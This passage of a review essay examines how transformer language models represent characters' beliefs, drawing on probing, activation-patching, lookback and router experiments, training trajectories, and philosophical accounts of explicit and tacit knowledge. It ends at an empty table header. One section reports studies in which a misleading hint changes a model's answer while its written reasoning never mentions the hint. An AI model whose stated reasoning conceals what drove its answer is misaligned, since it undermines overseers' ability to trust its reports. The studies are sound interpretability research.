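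A probe is trained to predict the belief state as accurately as possible, so it may rely on a weak signal if that signal has little noise. Later parts of the network may use a stronger but noisier signal elsewhere in the same vector. This also makes it harder to interpret the finding that shifting the activations along the probe's direction for Noor's view had no effect. The network may not have used her view, or it may have used a different direction that encodes it.

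Interventions can show that a network uses a representation, which probing can't. If editing the representation's content produces the prediction that the new content implies, the edit must have changed something the network uses.

Critics can object that a sufficiently flexible search will always find some edit that works, as Sutter and colleagues proved for unrestricted matchings. This objection applies more strongly to Steele and colleagues, because their method searches for the part of the activations that best changes the answer. In their defense, they allow only linear mappings and compare each effect with that of a random subspace. They also point to results that the search did not target. For example, a subspace trained on beliefs stated in the text also controlled beliefs that the model had to infer from what a character saw.

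The automata experiment is less vulnerable because Ehrlich and colleagues chose their directions by predicting activations from belief states, without looking at the effect on the output. The test could also fail, and sometimes did. In two pairs that included a different kind of two-state automaton, edits to one agent or the other closed 69 to 90 percent of the gap to the target prediction in three cases, but in the fourth the edit left the prediction further from the target than it was without the edit. The researchers don't know why. Those networks still predicted almost perfectly, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network's state can be edited this way.

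### Does the vehicle need a location?

A direction that involves every number in a vector may seem too spread out to count as Dennett's "physically structured object" or Steiner's distinct structure. A single neuron, one of the hidden units in a layer, would be much easier to point to.

However, a single neuron is unlikely to represent "Anna thinks the cup is blue". Training fixes what each neuron responds to before the network processes the story about Anna and her cup. Some neurons may respond to blue things and others to verbs of thinking, but the network must combine these responses with information about Anna as it processes the story, and the combination will be a pattern across many neurons.

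A reasonable requirement is that researchers can identify which pattern carries the content and change it without changing everything else. Ehrlich's subspaces largely meet this requirement. Between 13 and 58 percent of the subspace that encodes one agent lies within those that encode the others, but the researchers could still change most agents' belief states one at a time.

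## Beliefs worked out only when a question calls for them

A story with ten characters and ten objects raises a hundred questions about what one character believes about one object, and most of them will never be asked. A language model processes the whole story before it reaches any question. It could work out and store all hundred answers in advance, or it could record what happened and work out an answer when a question arrives. Recent experiments suggest that transformers mostly work out answers on demand.

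### Looking back at the story

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how a model finds such an answer. Its stories, called CausalToM, each have two characters who each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob believes one of the containers holds. If he has no way of knowing, the right answer is "unknown".

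The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model that got about 95 percent of the basic questions right. Prakash and colleagues repeated them on models with 405 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each experiment used 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

They found that the network labels things by their order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink. The network then uses these labels as follows:

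1. It labels Bob and the bottle at the tokens where the story mentions them.
2. At the token "beer", it copies both labels and adds the label for the drink. The vector there now links the first character, the first container and the first drink.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the network copies their labels to the last token of the prompt.
4. Attention matches these labels with the ones stored at "beer" and brings back the label "first drink".
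5. Attention then matches that label with the drinks in the story and brings back the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 "lookbacks". A lookback works like a library request, where the reader's slip and the book's spine carry the same number, and matching the two retrieves the book's contents.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which the right answer was *coffee*, the second drink in the story. They ran the model on another story, with new drinks and the characters in the opposite order, where the right answer was *tea*, the first drink. They then copied the vector at the last token from that run into the original run. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to *tea* in all 80 cases, as one would expect if the vector already contained the drink. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to *beer*, which was wrong for both stories. The vector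 must have carried something like "the first drink", which in the original story was beer.

Another experiment swapped the labels at the characters and containers. This had little effect on its own, because the model passed the swapped labels on to both the drinks and the question, so the labels in those two places still matched. When the researchers also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the question's labels changed, the model named the other drink.

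The vector at "beer" links Bob, the bottle and beer. It would be just as useful for answering what Bob poured, and nothing in these experiments shows that it represents what he believes. It resembles the registrations that Apperly and Butterfill attribute to infants, except that it links the agent and object to contents rather than a location. CausalToM could not easily have revealed more than this, because each character in its stories either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so nobody has a false belief.

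### Who can see whom

In a harder version, two sentences added after the story state whether each character can observe the other's actions. If Bob can observe Carla, he knows that the cup contains coffee. Information in the network only moves from earlier words to later ones, so the vector at "coffee" can't include the fact that Bob knows about it, and the network has to make that connection later.

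Prakash and colleagues propose that the network does so with a third lookback. The network forms a label for the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy at that sentence and passes another to later tokens. Those tokens use the label to look back and retrieve information about the observed character.

To test this, the researchers took stories in which Bob couldn't see Carla and replaced some vectors with those from a version in which he could. Replacing the vectors at the visibility sentence changed the answer from *unknown* to *coffee* only up to about layer 23. Replacing those at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between these layers, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced at once. The proposal predicts this, because changing only one copy of the label leaves two copies that don't match.

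Prakash and colleagues suspect that this lookback retrieves the label of the observed character, since blocking attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences disrupted the answers. With only two characters, they could not rule out other possibilities. When they added a third character, container and drink, the models could still answer the basic questions, but none could reliably take account of who saw whom.

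They also tested the 70-billion-parameter model on BigToM, the source of the story about Noor's oat milk, which does include false beliefs. The lookbacks appeared at similar layers, but the labels occupied different directions in the residual stream. The model seems to follow the same procedure in both sets of stories but encode the labels differently.

### No running record

A network could use lookbacks and still keep an up-to-date summary of the situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searched for such a summary using stories about seven boxes. Each story lists the boxes' contents, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

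The researchers trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's vector at the last token. Some probes predicted which box each object was in, regardless of which box the question was about. For objects mentioned in the story, they were right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Other probes predicted only whether an object was in the box in the question, and they were right almost 90 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also tried the full stop just before the question and found less information there than at the last token.

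They also looked for step-by-step updating across the layers, in which earlier layers would represent the box before a change and later layers would represent it afterwards. They found none, and concluded that the network gathers the relevant information in parallel once it is clear which box matters.

The models might keep a summary that linear probes can't read. But they also make mistakes that a proper summary would prevent. When an object is removed from a box in the story, the network attaches a tag that makes the object's name a less likely answer in general, instead of recording that this one box no longer contains it. Tang and colleagues predicted new errors from this finding, and the models made them. A model that doesn't track what is in each box is unlikely to track what each character thinks is in each box.

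### Stated and inferred beliefs

Steele and colleagues compare asserted beliefs, which the text states outright ("Anna believes the cup is blue"), with derived beliefs, which the model has to infer. In their derived cases, Anna paints the cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees only Anna paint it, and the model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is".

To find where a model represents the colour, the researchers used distributed alignment search. This method leaves the network's weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of directions in its activations so that swapping the components along those directions between a *blue* story and a *red* one also swaps the answers. They found one set of eight directions for asserted beliefs and another for derived ones, then tested each set on the other kind of belief.

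In base models, which have had no further training as assistants, the scores were between 0.74 and 0.97, where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect a set has on its own kind of belief. Steele and colleagues conclude that both kinds of belief fill the same "value slot". The two sets overlap only partly, sharing about three dimensions. The scores were less even in an assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, where the directions for asserted beliefs scored 0.47 on derived beliefs and the directions for derived beliefs scored 0.89 on asserted ones.

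Derived and asserted beliefs reach the slot differently. When the researchers changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the other colour in 99 percent of cases, and two other models did so about as often. Adding a sentence about who saw whom to a story with an asserted belief changed none of the Qwen models' answers and 5 percent of Mistral-7B's. This shows that derived beliefs depend on what the text says the character saw. It doesn't show which parts of the network derive them, though Steele and colleagues think a lookback of the kind Prakash describes is responsible.

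They also tested GPT-4o-mini on stories where the two routes could give different answers. When the story asserted a character's belief about an object's colour and then described the character watching someone paint it a different colour, the model named the new colour in 91 percent of cases. When the character didn't see the object being painted, the model named the asserted colour in 84 percent. When the story repeated the assertion after the character had watched the object being painted, the model always named the asserted colour.

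### Choosing between Anna's view and the facts

Steele and colleagues next used stories that contain both a belief and a conflicting fact, as in the example of Anna's cup. Directions found with questions about belief controlled answers about reality almost as well, at 89 to 95 percent of full strength in the Qwen and Mistral models, and the reverse was also true. In OLMo-2-7B, a model of a third design, the figures were 85 and 89 percent. This suggests that the value slot is not specific to beliefs. If it were, changing it should affect what the model says Anna thinks but not its answer about the real colour.

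The word "slot" can therefore mislead. The model keeps the two colours in the story about Anna separate but represents them in the same format, much as two library cards can have the same line for a title.

The choice between the two colours happens at the end of the question, where the researchers found a different set of directions that they call a router. Suppose the model has read about Anna's cup and must complete "The cup is". It normally answers with the true colour, *red*. The researchers take part of the vector from a separate text in which someone believes a bowl is green, and copy it into the last token of the query about the cup. The model would then answer *green* if the copied part carried a colour, or *blue*, the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if it carried an instruction to answer from the character's point of view. In every case, the model gave the colour that the character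 in its own story believed.

A second router switches a question about belief to the true colour. The two routers are nearly perpendicular. Using the wrong router had at most 28 percent of the right one's effect, below the 30 percent limit the researchers had set before testing the Mistral and OLMo models.

### Has the experiment found the model's own mechanism?

Steele and colleagues share the worry that their search may have found a way of controlling the network that the network doesn't itself use.

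Their best reply is an experiment in which they removed the part of OLMo-2-7B's activity that lay along a router's directions as it processed ordinary stories, without copying anything in. Removing the belief router cut correct answers about belief from 96 percent to zero, and removing the reality router cut correct answers about reality from 100 percent to 2 percent. In both cases the model moved towards the competing colour. Removing random directions or the router for the other question made almost no difference. Results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B, although it was less accurate to begin with. The network therefore depends on these directions when it processes stories normally.

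In another control, Steele and colleagues copied the belief router into a question that already asked about belief. This should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it partly disrupted the answers. They attribute the disruption to the texts they copied from, which they say put the network in a slightly unusual state. In Mistral the test was uninformative, because the router preserved 67 percent of answers and random directions preserved 63 percent. When the standard for success included this control, Qwen2.5-7B met it in three of five repeated runs.

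The tests also cover a narrow range of stories, which follow three templates and use four colours, with between 72 and 96 test items for each main result. The slot still behaved the same way when the stories were about materials instead of colours, and a router found with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". But Prakash and colleagues found that one model used different directions for two sets of stories, so the directions Steele and colleagues found might not control the same model's answers about a novel. Steele and colleagues provide good evidence that transformers can separate a colour from the choice of whose colour to report, but weaker evidence about how generally any particular slot or router applies.

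### What form does each part take?

| Part | Form | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The events of the story | Explicit | The network links characters, objects and contents in vectors that later layers read |
| The colour in a belief that the text states | Explicit | Changing the value slot changes the answer |
| A belief that the model has to infer, before the question | Derivable | The text provides what the model needs, but no experiment here found the belief already stored |
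| The colour in that belief, as the model answers | Explicit | It fills the same slot as a stated belief |
| The mark that makes the colour Anna's view | Disputed | The router can be understood in two ways |

Dennett's definitions fit the third row least well. Carol saw only Anna paint the cup, but this doesn't logically imply that she thinks it is blue, and the text states no principle that connects seeing with believing. Unless the network stores such a principle as a premise, her belief is derivable but not implicit in Dennett's sense. How training gives the network this principle is a question about its weights.

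Even in CausalToM, whose prompt includes instructions about belief, the model has to supply part of the connection between events and beliefs. The instructions say that characters form beliefs only when they act themselves or can observe an action. This makes acting or observing necessary for a belief, but doesn't say that either is sufficient. Together with the story, the instructions therefore imply that Bob has no belief about a cup he couldn't observe, but not that he believes there is beer in the bottle he filled.

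It is also hard to say when the derivation begins. When Prakash and colleagues blocked attention at the visibility sentence, the answers got worse, so the network may derive part of the belief there, before it reaches the question. The belief is "derivable" until the derivation is complete.

### Is the belief mark a state or a route?

There is a strong case that the router explicitly represents the mark. It is a distinct part of the activations, researchers can copy it from one text to another, and later layers respond to it consistently. It carries no colour, so it isn't just an encoding of the answer. It also has a counterpart for reality, which meets Dienes and Perner's requirement that a system be able to enter a different state when the facts are different. In one 14-billion-parameter model, questions about what Anna thinks Ben thinks had a separate router from the one for simple beliefs.

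The router's position supports the opposing view. It appears at the end of a question that has already asked what Anna thinks, and it determines which colour the network retrieves. That makes it look like the record of the next instruction in Cummins's fault-finding program, which directs the process without giving any part of the system the information that the power supply works. On this view, the network represents which answer to retrieve, and the fact that *blue* is only Anna's opinion is left implicit in the retrieval.

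The router is also not specific to belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested other phrases that open a context separate from present reality, such as "in the painting", "yesterday" and "if things were different". In three models of about 3 billion parameters, directions found for one kind of context also controlled the others, with average scores of 0.71 to 0.89. Belief was not distinct from the other kinds. The router may therefore do no more than signal that the colour should come from the other context, whether that context is Anna's mind or a portrait.

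The network could also mark the colour itself as belonging to the belief or to reality. In an assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished with perfect accuracy between colours from the clause about belief and colours from the clause about reality. But the two clauses begin with different words, which the network has already processed by the time it reaches the colour, so the probe may only be detecting the wording. Nobody changed this information to test whether the model uses it.

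The two cases are compatible because they involve different contents. The router explicitly represents which context the question is about, since later layers read that information from it. The evidence does not show that the router also represents *blue* as Anna's view. If it did, the same state would also affect answers to questions such as "Who thinks the cup is blue?" or "Is Anna mistaken?", but these experiments only asked for colours.

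There is some reason to expect such answers to diverge. In the companion study, Steele and colleagues also gave models a rule for sorting objects to different recipients by colour. The directions that controlled which colour a model reported differed from those that controlled the conclusion it drew from the colour. That task involved no beliefs, but this kind of separation would make a state less explicit on Clark's second dimension, the variety of uses a system can make of it.

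### Facts before false beliefs

If models derive beliefs from what happened in a story, they should learn to track events before they learn to answer questions about false beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested this on two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose developers have published copies saved during training.

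In one of their 192 passages, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is away or while he is watching. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave "garage" and "fridge" after "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". They also asked where the wine was at the start and at the end, who put it in the garage, and who moved it to the fridge.

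The largest OLMo 2 model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, generally learned to answer the factual questions before the ones about false beliefs, and it remained better at the factual ones. This pattern was clear for questions about where the object was and who moved it. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text, performed at chance on the false-belief task at every size.

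One result doesn't fit this account. The 13-billion-parameter model could often say where David wrongly thought the wine was, but when asked who had put it there, it kept naming Marta. A person who worked out David's belief from the events would need to know that David had put the wine in the garage. The model must have reached its answer in some other way, or from a less complete record of the story.

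The word "thinks" seems to be part of the explanation. During the initial training, the model beat chance on false beliefs only when the query contained that word. At about the time this began, the model also began to say wrongly that David thought the wine was in the garage even when he had watched Marta move it. It also favoured the garage after "Marta thinks", although Marta had moved the wine herself.

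The model's answers also depended on whether David had seen the move, so it was not simply naming the earlier location after every "thinks". But David's ignorance affected its answers about Marta too. It seems to have learned that somebody's view differed from the facts without properly connecting that view to the person who held it. A router that only switches away from reality could produce this kind of error, though nobody has looked for one in these copies.

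The order of learning therefore supports the idea that beliefs depend on a record of events, but doesn't prove it, since a model may learn an easier skill first without using it for the harder one. OLMo 2 is also much weaker than the best current models. Further training greatly improved its answers about David's false belief when the query didn't mention thinking, but it still made the mistakes caused by the word "thinks".

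### Writing the attribution down

A model that reasons in text before answering might write "Carol didn't see Ben paint the cup, so she thinks it's blue". Her belief is then in the model's input, like an asserted belief, and the model no longer has to derive it when it continues.

Such a sentence fits the definitions of explicitness better than any state discussed so far. It names the person, the attitude and the colour together, whereas the value slot carries only the colour. It also takes little work to understand and is relevant to many questions about Carol. Dennett adds that the system must read it, so a written attribution that played no part in the answer would fail his condition, like the file on the disk that the program never opens.

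Putting attributions into words helps some models. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) took stories in which a character misses an event and added a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before the description of that event. Models became much better at questions about false beliefs and no worse at questions about true ones. It then had models write out what the character did and didn't know. On BigToM's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 41 percent right when it answered directly, 56 percent when it reasoned step by step, and 86 percent with this method. The stronger GPT-4o rose from 89 to 96.5 percent.

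Steele and colleagues saw an even larger effect when they asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right only 9 percent of the time when it had to complete the sentence immediately. When the prompt took it through two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, the model was almost always right. It could evidently perform each step, but it didn't combine them without help.

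Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained to reason at length with similar models that answer more directly. On HiToM, a test with up to four levels of beliefs about beliefs, GPT-o3 scored 84 percent at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69 percent at its highest. Qwen3-8B scored 56 percent without long reasoning, 48 percent with it, and 71 percent when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

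Some of this may be an artefact of how the models were tested. Where they could, the researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered around that length, so some of them may have been cut off. Gong and colleagues also found that reasoning models did much better when the questions were not multiple-choice, which suggests that the models had been comparing the options instead of following the story.

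de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, are more positive. They wrote new versions of the small changes that Ullman had used to confuse earlier models, and found that reasoning models coped with them more consistently. They attribute this to greater reliability in finding the right solution, and doubt that the models have acquired a new way of thinking about minds. That would make written reasoning a better way of using an ability that the model already had.

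### Does the written sentence drive the answer?

A model's written reasoning may not show why it gave its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes a model's answer while its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when models reached opposite answers to the same question, the steps they wrote were usually almost as similar as when the answers agreed. GPT-4o's reasoning, however, did change with its answer.

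Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether the reasoning steps a model writes down affect its final answer. Their puzzles use invented names and require the model to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down the result of each step. They replaced the activations at the tokens for one of these results with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. In Qwen3-4B, the final answer changed to the one implied by the new result in 77 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when they made the replacement at a random position. Changing the original fact in the prompt succeeded in 83 percent of cases, so the written steps carried almost all the influence that this method could have detected.

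The results varied with model size. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate fell from 68 percent for chains of two facts to 30 percent for chains of six. A simpler and common test, which edits the text instead of the activations, gave higher success rates for both models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the edited text is available throughout the network, whereas the activation edit changes a single layer.

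In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) applied the simpler test to a wider range of problems. They inserted an error into a model's reasoning and made the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 4 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22 percent on general knowledge questions and 41 percent on a set of hard reasoning problems. In almost all the mathematics problems, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

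Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning matters more when the task is hard for the model. The model may still have used its written reasoning in mathematics, despite their low figure, if it detected that the faulty step conflicted with the question and corrected it without writing the correction down. But the greater importance of written reasoning on hard tasks matches what Steele and colleagues found with beliefs. A capable model can complete "Anna thinks the cup is" in a single pass, so writing out Anna's belief first may add little, whereas the base model that failed on Anna's view of Ben's belief needed the intermediate step.

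None of these four studies of written reasoning tested attributions of belief. A direct test would let a model write "Carol thinks the cup is blue", change *blue* to *red* in the activations at that point, and then ask what colour Carol will name and whether seeing a red cup will surprise her. If both answers changed to match, the sentence would be an explicit attribution that the model uses. This result still wouldn't explain how the model chose *blue*, because the network had to select that word in one pass through its layers, before the sentence existed.

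## What is held only in the weights

A model may read in a story that Carol watched Anna paint the cup blue, but stories rarely include the principle that people believe what they see. If the model relies on that principle to answer questions about Carol, it must have learned it in training, and the weights are the only lasting product of training.

Weights can hold two kinds of content about other people's beliefs. The first is general rules for attributing beliefs. One such rule is that people believe what they have seen, which is why Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard. Another is that beliefs persist until something changes them, which is why he still thinks so later. The second kind is facts about particular believers. For example, a model can report that the ancient astronomer Ptolemy thought the Earth stood still at the centre of the universe, without being given any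 text about him.

For Anna, the weights can supply only the rules, because her belief first comes up in the story. Ptolemy's opinion is the same in every prompt, so the weights could hold the whole attribution. They might also hold only an association, because training texts mention Ptolemy and an Earth-centred universe together so often that a network could link the two without marking the second as something he believed. Such a network would answer the obvious question correctly, but might fail if asked which modern discovery would have surprised him.

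### Many facts in the same numbers

A network doesn't set aside one weight for each fact. A network with four weights shows how this can work. It receives four numbers for each thinker, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The total should be +1 if the thinker put the Earth at the centre and −1 if he put the Sun there.

| Thinker | Input | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +1 |
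| Aristotle | 1, 1, −1, −1 | +1 |
| Copernicus | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 |

The same four weights, 0.25, 0.75, −0.25 and 0.25, give all three answers. For Ptolemy the total is 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, and for Copernicus it is 0.25 − 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −1. Every weight contributes to every answer. If we set the second weight to zero, all three totals shrink to a quarter of their size, even though no rule connects the three opinions.

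We can still change one opinion without changing the others, so the three facts are separable even though none has a weight of its own. For example, if we change all four weights, to 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, the network represents Copernicus as also putting the Earth at the centre, while the totals for Ptolemy and Aristotle stay at 1.

Four weights can hold four such facts without interference, because four inputs can all be at right angles to one another. If the network has to store more, the inputs must overlap, and each fact slightly disturbs the others. Researchers call this overlap superposition, and large networks seem to tolerate a lot of it.

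Superposition makes it hard to argue that the weights explicitly represent any one of these facts. Steiner's definition requires a distinct structure for each content, and here all three share the same four numbers. Dennett's definition requires a mechanism that reads the representation, but in this network the weights are themselves the mechanism that turns an input into an answer, and no other part of the network reads them.

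A lookup table has a separate entry for Ptolemy even when nobody asks about him. The network resembles a table in that each input brings out its own answer and an edit can replace a single answer, but no distinct state carries Ptolemy's opinion until the network computes the total, which is an activation. Until then his opinion is derivable in only one step, so by Kirsh's measure it is almost as explicit as it would be in an activation.

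### Rules that no feature stands for

Interpretability researchers often search language models for features, which are directions in the activations that represent something, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into these features. Anthropic has trained one with 34 million features.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) questions an assumption behind much interpretability research, which Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a network computes passes through directions in its activation space, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If so, a long enough list of these features would describe the network completely.

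Smith's objection comes from Dennett. A chess-playing network probably represents the board, but it still has to choose a move. It could look up a stored rule about how knights move, or it could have circuits and rules of thumb that together produce legal knight moves, with no feature that stands for the rule. In the second case, a catalogue of the network's features might include knights and squares but leave out how knights move.

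Models can recall things for which nobody has found a feature, and some researchers infer from this that their catalogues of features are incomplete. Smith points out that this follows only if all knowledge takes the form of features. A search that found no feature for "people believe what they have seen" would therefore not show that the network lacks the rule. Finding a feature can also leave the main question open. If a feature is active whenever the text is in Arabic, we know that the network has recognised Arabic, but not how it did so.

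One reader of the post doubted that any existing technique could tell whether the hypothesis is false or is true of features that people can't interpret. Smith answered that a mechanism with a clear function that was hard to describe in terms of directions would be evidence against the hypothesis. Another reader asked whether a transformer's hidden layers weren't obvious examples. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but added that an influential theory explains those layers as approximate operations on directions and treats the rest as noise. The reader replied that the hypothesis doesn't claim much if the operations can be arbitrarily non-linear.

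The reader who doubted existing techniques also wondered whether anyone could build a toy model in which some content was only tacit. The adding circuit is one, since it follows the rule for carrying without storing it anywhere. Another suggestion was to measure tacitness by how hard a task is for a network to learn. Smith rejected this because two systems can do the same task, one by consulting a rule and the other by searching through possible moves, so we can't infer from the task's difficulty which kind of system we have.

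In a later review of the post, Smith wished it had been more confident. Smith argued that a regress refutes any version of the hypothesis on which each feature has its own meaning, because if a network understands a concept by activating a feature, something must then understand the feature. However, a defender can accept that some operations have no features and still hold that everything the network represents has one. The knight example supports a better argument, which doesn't depend on a regress. Features are patterns of activation, and a rule built into the weights need never appear among them.

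### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

If no feature corresponds to a rule, something else must distinguish a network that has the rule from one that merely gives the right answers. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know a grammar. Many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, so it was unclear what made one set the one that guides the behaviour. Chandler's answer to a similar worry appealed to the network's function. Martin Davies gave a causal answer in 1990. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's answer to language models.

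Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule:

1. **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
2. **Causal systematicity:** where a group of inputs and outputs shares a pattern of meaning, a single component of the system produces all the outputs in the group.
3. **Syntactic structure:** the inputs in the group share a physical property, which brings that component into action.

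In three stories, Anna sees a blue cup, Ben sees a green door, and Carol sees a red hat. One network might use the same component in all three cases to infer what someone believes from what they saw. Another might have memorised each story separately. Both would give the same answers, but only the network with the shared component would meet the second condition. Davies's account therefore requires more than a disposition to answer correctly but doesn't require a stored rule, so the adding circuit satisfies it and the lookup table doesn't.

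Davies doubted that neural networks could meet the third condition. In the networks of the time, the pattern of activity for "coffee" depended on the context, so "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" might have no pattern in common. Without a shared property, nothing would ensure that the same component dealt with both.

Budding replies that this condition is too strict. A transformer represents words with similar meanings by vectors that are close together, and closeness may be enough to send them through the same component. The evidence comes from experiments on stored facts by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022. They disrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the Eiffel Tower's location, then restored them piece by piece to find which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to the hidden layers in the middle of the network. They then rewrote weights there to give the tower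 a new location. The model also used the new location when answering paraphrases of the original question, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model generated text about passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

An edit to one component changed a whole set of related answers, as Davies's second condition predicts. Budding considers the evidence preliminary. Some edits also changed unrelated facts, and others failed to generalise. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits to the places tracing had identified, so tracing may not find the component that normally produces the answer.

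A simpler reply to Davies's example is that a transformer starts by looking up a fixed vector for each token, so "coffee" normally enters the network in the same form in every sentence, and context changes it only later. This does not help much with attribution rules, because no single word marks every case of seeing. Anna may watch the cup, glance at it or stand beside it while Ben paints. A rule about what she saw needs Budding's weaker condition. Even that may not be enough, because "Anna saw the cup" and "Anna never saw the cup" may have similar vectors, but the rule has to treat them in opposite ways.

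The Eiffel Tower edit is also a better model for the Ptolemy case than for Anna's. It shows that different wordings of a single fact depend on one component, but a rule for attributing beliefs has to cover different people, objects and events. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced are a more promising candidate for such a rule, since the network seems to apply the same procedure whichever character and container the question names.

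### A test for a common cause

Davies's second condition suggests damaging the parts of a network that produce its attributions. Many attributions should be impaired together if one rule underlies them, but separately if the network has a different shortcut for each kind of story. Shortcuts are a serious possibility. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, urge researchers to test whether associative learning could explain the models' success on Kosinski's stories, as animal behaviour researchers do before crediting an animal with theory of mind.

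Suppose there are four kinds of story, and each round of damage has a 20 percent chance of destroying any given component.

| Outcome of one round of damage | One shared component | Four separate components |
|---|---|---|
| A given kind of story fails | 20% | 20% |
| All four kinds fail | 20% | 0.16% |
| No kind fails | 80% | 41% |

Over many rounds, damage lowers the average score by the same amount in both networks, so a drop in the average is not evidence for a rule. The networks differ in how often the four kinds fail together.

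Even joint failure has other explanations. Damage that stopped the model from following a story would worsen its answers on all four kinds of story, whether or not they shared a rule about beliefs. To rule this out, researchers need control questions that are just as hard to read but involve no beliefs. Superposition could also cause joint failure, as when deleting one weight weakened the answers about Ptolemy, Aristotle and Copernicus. And researchers who search for the damage that most reduces the average over four kinds of story may find damage that disrupts four separate shortcuts at once. It is safer to find the component using one kind of story and then test the damage on another.

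Which answers go wrong also depends on what the model falls back on when it loses the rule. If it names the object's real location, it will still be right whenever the character saw the move, so only its false-belief answers will be wrong. If it names the original location, its false-belief answers will be right by accident and its true-belief answers will be wrong. In both cases, the model's answer no longer depends on whether the character saw the move.

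### Forty-one models and one kind of story

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured that difference in 41 undamaged models. Like Rivière and colleagues, they used stories in which a character sees or misses an object being moved, and compared the probabilities each model gave the two locations. The stories covered twelve scenarios, each in sixteen versions.

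Whether the character had seen the move reliably affected the answers of 14 of the 41 models. The best models were right 74.5 percent of the time and the average was 56.4 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for people. A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. This test gives no evidence that the other 27 models follow a rule whose basis researchers could look for.

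The study also asked how far the statistics of language could explain people's answers. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* argues that if a model's probabilities predicted everything about how people respond, theory of mind could in principle come from exposure to language alone. If what the character saw still helped to predict people's answers after accounting for the model's probabilities, people would seem to need something more than that exposure. It did help, for all 41 models. However, this shows only that these models hadn't extracted enough from their training texts, and the sample left out the strongest models of the time.

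Models favoured the original location more after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The difference looks like the effect of a word cue, because a rule for inferring John's belief from what he saw would give the same answer to both. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" often introduces something doubtful or false, so a model could learn to associate the word with error. Rivière and colleagues saw a similar association develop during training.

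But people showed the same bias, and the size of the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. Few would conclude that people have no general understanding of how seeing leads to believing. A system can have a rule and also respond to cues, so the bias is weak evidence that the 14 sensitive models lack a rule. The study can't show that they have one either, because all its scenarios involve a moved object and a shortcut for moved objects could produce the same sensitivity.

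### Changing one weight in a hundred thousand

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) damaged the weights directly in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, later published as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. They wrote stories about moved objects and misleading labels, and estimated how much the model's error on the final word depended on each weight. They selected the most sensitive weights, excluding any that also mattered for ordinary text, and replaced each one with the average of the unselected weights in the same matrix.

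The largest group of marked weights tested was about five in every 100,000, and the reported group was much smaller for some models. Changing the marked weights lowered the average score on Kosinski's stories in all 14 models of the usual transformer design, though the drop was negligible in one. Changing the same number of weights at random had almost no effect.

Those averages combine two kinds of false-belief story with six kinds of control in which the character's belief is true. The table separates them for four of the models and shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the damage.

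| Model | False belief, misleading label | False belief, moved object | True-belief controls |
|---|---|---|---|
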